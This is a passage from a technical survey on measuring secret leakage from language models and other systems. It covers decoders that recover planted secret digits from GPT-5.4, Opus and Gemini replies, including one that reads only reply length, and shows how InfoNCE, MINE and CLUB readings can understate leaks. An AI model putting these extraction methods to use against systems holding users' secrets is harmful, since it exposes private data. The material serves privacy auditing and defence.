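The auditor must be able to plant secrets, and the result holds only for secrets planted in the same way. Fairoze and colleagues found that recovery can depend heavily on how the secret is presented. When they introduced a two-digit number as a secret code, with three other numbers nearby, their decoder recovered it from GPT-5.4 49% of the time. When they listed it in a file of personal notes, among six other numbers, recovery fell to 1%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recovery was 54% in the first case and 60% in the second.

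Collecting the training data can also be expensive. At August prices, the 10,000 queries for two-digit secrets cost about $7 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $523 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The adaptive attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000 for Opus.

The auditor must also fix the decoder before looking at the test secrets. Fairoze and colleagues report the best result over 18 prompts and several decoders, so their figures for remaining entropy are probably somewhat too low and the leaks in the table somewhat too high. In their control, decoders trained on shuffled secrets did almost no better than chance, so the leaks themselves are unlikely to be an artefact. An auditor who wants to try many decoders can correct for picking the best one. With 100 decoders and 100 recovered keys, each decoder needs a confidence level of 99.95% instead of 95%, which lowers the certified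 leak from 124 bits to 118.

A weak decoder is a harder problem because it can't be detected from a low reading alone. In one experiment, Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder on replies given under their standard secrecy instruction and tested it on replies given under other instructions. For Opus, it recovered 64% of digits under a long, formal secrecy policy and 5% under a one-line request for privacy. They conclude that firmer instructions cause more leakage, and they did find that Opus avoided the secret number less under the one-line request. But they never retrained the decoder, so some of the difference may be because it had learned the wrong clues for the other instructions.

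GPT-5.4 nano is a similar case. In that experiment, the decoder's log-loss for nano was between 10.7 and 11.5 bits, worse than the 6.64 bits of a uniform guess, so the leakage estimate was negative. Fairoze and colleagues argue that nano's replies contain too little information to decode, because more training data didn't help. But that shows only that this kind of decoder had stopped improving. In the test with real prompts, a different decoder used only the length of nano's replies, with all digits removed, and recovered the single secret digit 26% of the time.

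## Two defended systems with low leakage readings

A low reading such as GPT-5.4 nano's is most harmful when someone takes it as proof that a defence works. In 2026, the question of whether low readings prove this arose for two defended systems. One is an encrypted radio link whose designers trained it to keep its InfoNCE reading low. The other is a language model split between two computers, which researchers had offered as private because its MINE readings were near zero.

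### An encrypted link trained against its own reading

In *Leakage-Aware Encrypted Semantic Communication with Key-Conditioned Signal Perturbation*, Kaaki, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to send sentences over a simulated radio channel. The sender, Alice, turns a sentence of up to 30 tokens into 480 numbers, using a key she shares with the receiver, Bob. The eavesdropper, Eve, receives a noisy copy of the same signal but does not have the key.

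An earlier version of this system already rewarded Alice when Bob reconstructed the sentence well and penalised her when Eve did. Kaaki and colleagues added a penalty proportional to an InfoNCE reading. They also tried having Alice add a small disturbance to the signal, which Bob removes with the key.

The secret in this reading is the network's internal representation of the unencrypted sentence, and the output is the representation that Eve gets by decoding the signal. The batch size is 512, so the reading can't exceed 9 bits. The target is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. Training raises the weight of the penalty when the reading is above the target and lowers it when below.

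The table gives results with the signal about 16 times as strong as the noise. On the fading channel, the signal's strength also varies at random. The BLEU score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words and word pairs match the original sentence.

| Channel | Training | Bob's BLEU | Eve's BLEU | Reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Earlier system | 0.892 | 0.233 | no critic |
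| Steady | With disturbance | 0.805 | 0.188 | no critic |
| Steady | With InfoNCE penalty | 0.877 | 0.071 | 1.18 |
| Steady | With both | 0.850 | 0.073 | 1.08 |
| Fading | Earlier system | 0.745 | 0.193 | no critic |
| Fading | With disturbance | 0.690 | 0.173 | no critic |
| Fading | With InfoNCE penalty | 0.659 | 0.072 | 0.97 |
| Fading | With both | 0.673 | 0.073 | 0.92 |

Most of the protection came from the InfoNCE penalty, which cut Eve's score by more than two thirds on the steady channel and barely lowered Bob's. The disturbance alone lowered Bob's score more than Eve's on both channels.

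Most of the readings missed their target. Kaaki and colleagues list twelve, covering three noise levels, and ten were above 0.72 bits. One likely reason is that the penalty has a maximum weight. Even at that maximum, lowering the reading by one bit counts for no more than lowering Bob's loss by 0.24 bits.

A true leak of 0.72 bits would not be small either. If all of it concerned one yes-or-no question about the sentence, with both answers equally likely beforehand, Eve could answer correctly 95% of the time. Kaaki and colleagues state that the target applies only to the InfoNCE reading and doesn't limit the true mutual information.

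### What the link's low numbers leave open

Eve's score is separate evidence, but it covers only one eavesdropper, a two-layer network trained alongside Alice. Kaaki and colleagues warn that a larger eavesdropper, or one retrained after Alice's networks are final, might reconstruct more.

Their own figures suggest that the critic found information that Eve's decoder didn't use. With the InfoNCE penalty, Eve's score stayed between 0.071 and 0.074 at all three noise levels on both channels, as we would expect from a decoder that ignores the signal and writes common words. But on the fading channel, the InfoNCE reading rose from 0.46 to 0.97 bits as the noise fell.

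The critic can miss information because it reduces the 30 positions of a sentence to their mean, maximum and standard deviation, which discards much of the word order. Alice also learned to lower this critic's reading, which could be done by removing information from the signal or by rearranging it into a form the critic can't detect. To tell these apart, an auditor would have to freeze Alice's networks and train new critics, preferably of a different design.

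Kaaki and colleagues note that the reading can't exceed log B, where B is the batch size. Because their readings are far below 9 bits, they see no sign of saturation. That is reasonable if the leak is spread evenly over all sentences, but an average can't exclude a leak confined to a few of them. A link that exposed 13% of sentences completely and revealed nothing about the rest would also have a best reading of 1.18 bits. If each sentence held 100 bits, that link would leak an average of 13 bits per sentence. A competent eavesdropper on it would have a BLEU score of at least 0.13, so Eve's score of 0.071 shows that she, at least, was not reading 13% of the sentences.

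They also warn against comparing readings between versions of the system, because each version had its own separately trained critic. That warning applies to their claim that the disturbance lowers leakage by 5% to 9%. Across the six comparisons in their results, the reduction ranges from 2% to 13%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the 0.10-bit difference on the steady channel at the lowest noise level is no larger than the variation between runs. The earlier system had no critic, so the readings can't show how much the InfoNCE penalty itself reduced the leak.

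### When the critic matches every pair

A defence trained this way can fail when the leak is large. Alice improves by calculating how a small change to her signal would change the critic's scores, and how that would change the reading. Once the critic can match every pair, small changes in the scores no longer affect the reading, so Alice can't use the calculation to reduce the leak.

Suppose that the critic scores the true candidate Δ higher than each of the 511 false ones. The softmax then gives the true candidate the probability

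p = 1 / (1 + 511 e^−Δ).

The per-output score is 9 + log₂ p bits. Measured in nats, it changes at a rate of 1 − p as Δ changes.

| Score difference (Δ) | Probability of the true candidate (p) | Per-output score (bits) | Rate of change (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.00 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 22.5% | 6.85 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 8.97 | 0.023 |
| 15 | 99.98% | 9.00 | 0.00016 |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 9.00 | 0.000001 |

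At Δ = 15, altering the signal to make the true sentence slightly harder to recognise barely changes the reading. Alice therefore gets the weakest gradient when the critic recognises the true sentence most easily. The critic also stops learning, because its loss has the same gradient with the opposite sign.

Raising the penalty's weight doesn't solve this. With the reading at 9 bits, the link's rule would bring the weight to its maximum within about 230 training rounds, but the gradient it multiplies would still be close to zero. Rounding makes the problem worse. At Δ = 25, the false candidates together add seven billionths to 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the computed loss is exactly zero.

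The link's final readings show no sign that this happened. The risk is greater when a defence starts with a system that leaks far more than log K, such as an assistant that copies its key into every reply.

### FlatNCE as a repair

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, had traced the poor results of contrastive training with small batches to this vanishing gradient. Their replacement, FlatNCE, leaves the true candidate out of the sum. For a true candidate with score fᵢ, the loss is

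Σⱼ exp(fⱼ − fᵢ) / [the same sum, treated as a constant],

where j runs over the false candidates only. The numerator and denominator are the same number, so the loss is always 1. Its gradient isn't zero, however, because training adjusts only the numerator.

For each output, the InfoNCE gradient is exactly 1 − p times the FlatNCE gradient. Both gradients move the scores in the same direction, but FlatNCE's doesn't shrink as the critic's confidence grows. At Δ = 15, it is about 6,400 times larger than InfoNCE's.

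Chen and colleagues tested FlatNCE on image recognition. On a set of small colour photographs, FlatNCE with batches of 16 was about as accurate as InfoNCE with batches of 128. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a simple classifier reached 59.7% accuracy using features from FlatNCE and 57.1% using those from InfoNCE, after equally long training. Larger batches still helped both methods. These tests trained networks to preserve information, whereas a defence would reverse the sign of the objective to remove it. They therefore support the argument about gradients but don't show that a defence trained with FlatNCE leaks less.

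FlatNCE can't measure leakage either, since its value is always 1. The paper's main text describes it as a lower bound on mutual information, which can't be literally true when the mutual information is zero, as the appendix notes. A designer still needs a separate estimate to compare the leakage with a target. Chen and colleagues obtained one by using InfoNCE with a very large pool of false candidates. Across their trained networks, that estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with recognition accuracy, while the usual small-batch estimate showed no clear relationship with accuracy.

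### Near-zero readings from a split language model

In split learning, a client keeps the raw text on its own device and runs part of a neural network there, while a remote server runs the rest. The client and server exchange the network's internal values, called activations, and the gradients used for training, either of which can reveal the text.

Politis and Pappas re-examined six investigations of such systems from one research programme. One of these had concluded from near-zero MINE readings on a defended connection that the leak stayed within a small budget. Politis and Pappas object that the formula behind MINE is only a lower bound, and that adding a second lower bound, as that investigation did, doesn't help.

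Their proof applies the constant critic mentioned earlier to a full copy of an 8-bit secret (one of 256 equally likely symbols). If every score is 0, the average over real pairs is 0. The exponential of every score is 1, so the term that MINE subtracts is log₂ 1, which is also 0. The reading is therefore 0 bits even with unlimited data.

One could fairly object that nobody would use such a critic, and that any reasonable network would soon learn to recognise a plain copy. The example shows only that a reading can be near zero even when information leaks. How much reassurance such a reading gives in practice depends on whether real defences produce leaks that trained networks miss.

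In another of the six investigations, the client multiplied its activations by a secret rotation, which preserves every distance and angle between tokens. Without the key, a decoder that processed one position at a time recovered only 3.7% of tokens. But an attacker who already knew the text behind some of the activations could use them to undo the rotation. With the split after the first layer, about 260 known examples were enough to recover half of the tokens. The traffic therefore contained information that the simple decoder couldn't use.

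A reading can also be low because the auditor left out part of what the observer sees. In a third investigation, the client hid its real data among decoys. Tests on the activations alone stayed within the researchers' privacy limit. But the server also received gradients, which were exactly zero for every decoy, so it could separate real data from decoys in all 4,096 frames the researchers inspected in each run. Tests that used both activations and gradients exceeded the limit.

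### What a low reading is good for

Politis and Pappas classify a near-zero MINE reading as a "non-detection", meaning that one kind of critic did not detect a leak. This has some value if the critic would probably have detected a real leak. In one set of their experiments, each probe (a small network trained to extract one kind of information) first had to detect a known leak and stay near zero on shuffled data. Only 4 of the 24 required probes passed. A low result from any of the other 20 would have meant little, but the 4 that passed were enough to prove leaks in 13 of the 19 systems.

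An auditor can check a mutual-information estimate in the same way, by adding a leak of known size and repeating the measurement. If Alice sent 1% of her sentences over the encrypted link without encrypting them, the reading would rise by at most 0.09 bits. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.03 to 0.12 bits, so comparing average readings from different runs would probably not reveal the fault. A histogram of per-output scores might, because the unencrypted sentences would score close to 9 bits.

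The readings also take little compute. The link's critic added about one million parameters to a model of 45 million, and only during training. A designer can therefore calculate a reading for every version of a system, whereas running a full attack on each would be impractical. The comparison is fair only if every version is tested with the same design of critic, batch size, training data and number of training steps. Each version needs its own trained critic, because each arranges Eve's numbers differently. Even a fair comparison shows only which version leaks less to that kind of critic.

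A reading can also reveal a leak that an attack has missed. The link's reading was about one bit, although Eve's decoder recovered almost nothing. A low but clearly positive reading on fresh data is therefore a reason to investigate the system further rather than pass it.

### Why a privacy guarantee needs an upper bound

The difference between lower and upper bounds becomes important when someone puts a reading into a theorem. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study chains of language-model agents, each with its own secret. They prove that if agent i's output leaks at most εᵢ bits about its own secret, the final output of N agents leaks at most

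Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ bits

about all the secrets together. With five agents and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the total is at most 3.1 bits.

To keep the individual leaks small, the defense trains the agents to lower a MINE reading. But the theorem requires upper bounds on those leaks. If each agent has a reading of 0.1 bits and a true leak of 1 bit, the theorem allows a total leak of up to 31 bits.

The proof also assumes that later outputs depend on an agent's inputs only through what that agent passes on. This assumption fails when two agents read the same request. Suppose the request contains a random digit, and the first agent adds it to a secret digit and outputs only the last digit of the sum. That output alone reveals nothing about the secret, but a later agent that has also read the request can subtract the random digit and print the secret.

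### Limits from the size of the output

The simplest upper bound comes from counting possible outputs. An output can't leak more bits than it contains, so a system that always returns exactly ten digits leaks at most 10 × log₂ 10 = 33.2 bits per reply. This bound requires no critic and holds for every secret. It also limits maximal leakage, so an attacker's chance of guessing a random 128-bit key after one reply is at most about 2⁻⁹⁵.

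The count has to include everything the observer can see. If the delay before a reply can take 16 distinguishable values, it can carry another 4 bits. The limit applies to each reply separately, so four replies could carry a 128-bit key.

For free text, the limit is too loose to help, since a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry 1,561 bits. The encrypted link has the same problem. With the signal about 16 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's formula for the capacity of the steady channel allows Eve's 480 numbers to carry about 980 bits. A sentence of 30 tokens from the link's vocabulary of 64,742 contains at most 479 bits, so the channel noise alone doesn't rule out Eve recovering the whole sentence.

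### CLUB and its condition

Another approach is to estimate an upper bound from data. The best-known estimator of this kind is CLUB, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound. A model q(s|y) learns to predict the secret from the output, and the estimate is

E_real[log₂ q(s|y)] − E_unrelated[log₂ q(s|y)],

which is how much more probability, on a logarithmic scale, the model gives to true secrets than to unrelated ones.

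If the model's probabilities are exactly right, CLUB equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the unrelated pairs from the real ones. That divergence is never negative, so CLUB is an upper bound. If each reply gives the right answer to a yes-or-no secret 64% of the time, the leak is 0.057 bits and CLUB gives 0.116, about twice as much. If the reply copies a password, CLUB is infinite, because a perfect model assigns zero probability to every wrong password.

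An auditor has only a learned model. Heerklotz, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design*, write that CLUB with a learned model "remains an upper bound under mild conditions". We can work out what it requires. Let P be the real distribution of secrets and outputs, U the distribution of unrelated pairs, and Q the distribution obtained by drawing real outputs and letting the model choose the secrets. Then

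CLUB estimate = I(S;Y) + D(U‖Q) − D(P‖Q).

The estimate is an upper bound only if the model's distribution is at least as close to the real pairs as to the unrelated ones, measured by these divergences. A model that has learned nothing does not meet this condition. It gives every secret the same probability whatever the output, so the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero. CLUB can therefore miss a leak for the same reason that a constant critic can.

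The next table shows the CLUB estimate for a copied 8-bit secret when the model gives the right secret the probability in the left column and divides the rest equally among the other 255.

| Probability of the right secret | CLUB estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (a blind guess) | 0.0 |
| 10% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 8.0 |
| 90% | 11.1 |
| 99.9% | 17.9 |

The true leak is 8 bits throughout. The estimate becomes an upper bound once the probability passes about 51%, but an auditor can't check the condition in general. By the formula above, the difference between the two divergences equals the difference between the estimate and the true leak, so checking the condition would require knowing the true leak.

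Heerklotz and colleagues measure leakage from codes that mix random bits into a message to protect it from an eavesdropper on a noisy channel. These codes spread each message bit over many transmitted bits, which makes the leak hard for a neural network to detect. The researchers report that earlier estimators significantly underestimated the leak for codes much longer than 16 bits, and they designed a more suitable model for codes of up to 255 bits. They also use the estimate to decide how many secret bits a code can carry. If the estimate is too low, that number will be too high, and some of the bits treated as secret may leak.

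The owner of a language model can estimate an upper bound on leakage, using the one described by Poole and colleagues. This bound requires p(y|s), the probability of each reply given the secret in the model's context, which the model supplies. The owner plants secrets, collects replies, and uses each reply's probability under a context without a secret as a stand-in for the overall distribution. The estimate still has sampling error, which matters most when a few replies reveal a great deal. The method also needs the exact probabilities the system used to choose each token, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

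### A guarantee built into a text generator

The remaining option is to design the system so that its leakage has a proven limit. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani did this for their text generator, whose secret is which of 128 portions of a private corpus is the real one. For each portion, they trained a small add-on to the public model GPT-2. The corpus has 2,064 records, and each appears in 64 of the 128 portions, so an attacker guessing whether the real portion contains a given record starts with a 50% chance of being right.

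To produce a token, the system goes through these steps:

1. The public model proposes its 200 most likely tokens.
2. Each of the 128 private models votes for one of them.
3. The system measures how much the votes disagree, giving more weight to the models that its earlier output makes more likely to be the real one.
4. It adds noise to the real model's vote, in proportion to the disagreement, and releases the token that comes out on top.

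If all 128 models agree on a token, it reveals nothing about which model is real, and the system adds no noise. This happened at 83% of positions in ordinary text. When they disagree, the system adds enough noise to keep the leak within a fixed budget per token. The budgets add up, so the leak from a whole text is at most the budget per token times the number of tokens, even if a user chooses each prompt after seeing the earlier replies.

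Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared this limit with their direct estimate of the leak for three budgets and five text lengths, with 100 sessions per budget. The estimate was between 17.0% and 18.8% of the proven limit in all 15 cases. At the largest budget, for example, 4,096 tokens could leak at most 0.090 bits and leaked about 0.016.

The gap probably comes from the unanimous tokens, which use up budget without leaking anything. In similar tests, the models disagreed at 16% to 17% of positions, close to the measured share of the budget. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani call this explanation suggestive because they didn't record the disagreements in the same sessions.

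The proven limit also implies that, at the strictest setting, an attacker who has seen a million tokens will be right at most 51.08% of the time when guessing whether the real portion contains a given record. The system still kept at least 74% of the accuracy gain from training on the private text. Running 128 models made it about five times slower than running one.

The measured 17% is not a safe basis for a larger number of tokens, because the tests used ordinary prompts and an attacker could look for prompts on which the models disagree more often. Repetitive text would make the measured leak look smaller. When the system always chose the most likely token, its output fell into loops, and the models agreed at 96% of positions in 256-token texts, compared with 83% in 16-token texts. The proof covers all of these cases as long as the software follows it exactly. Rounding a very small disagreement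 down to zero, for example, would break that condition by removing noise that the proof requires.
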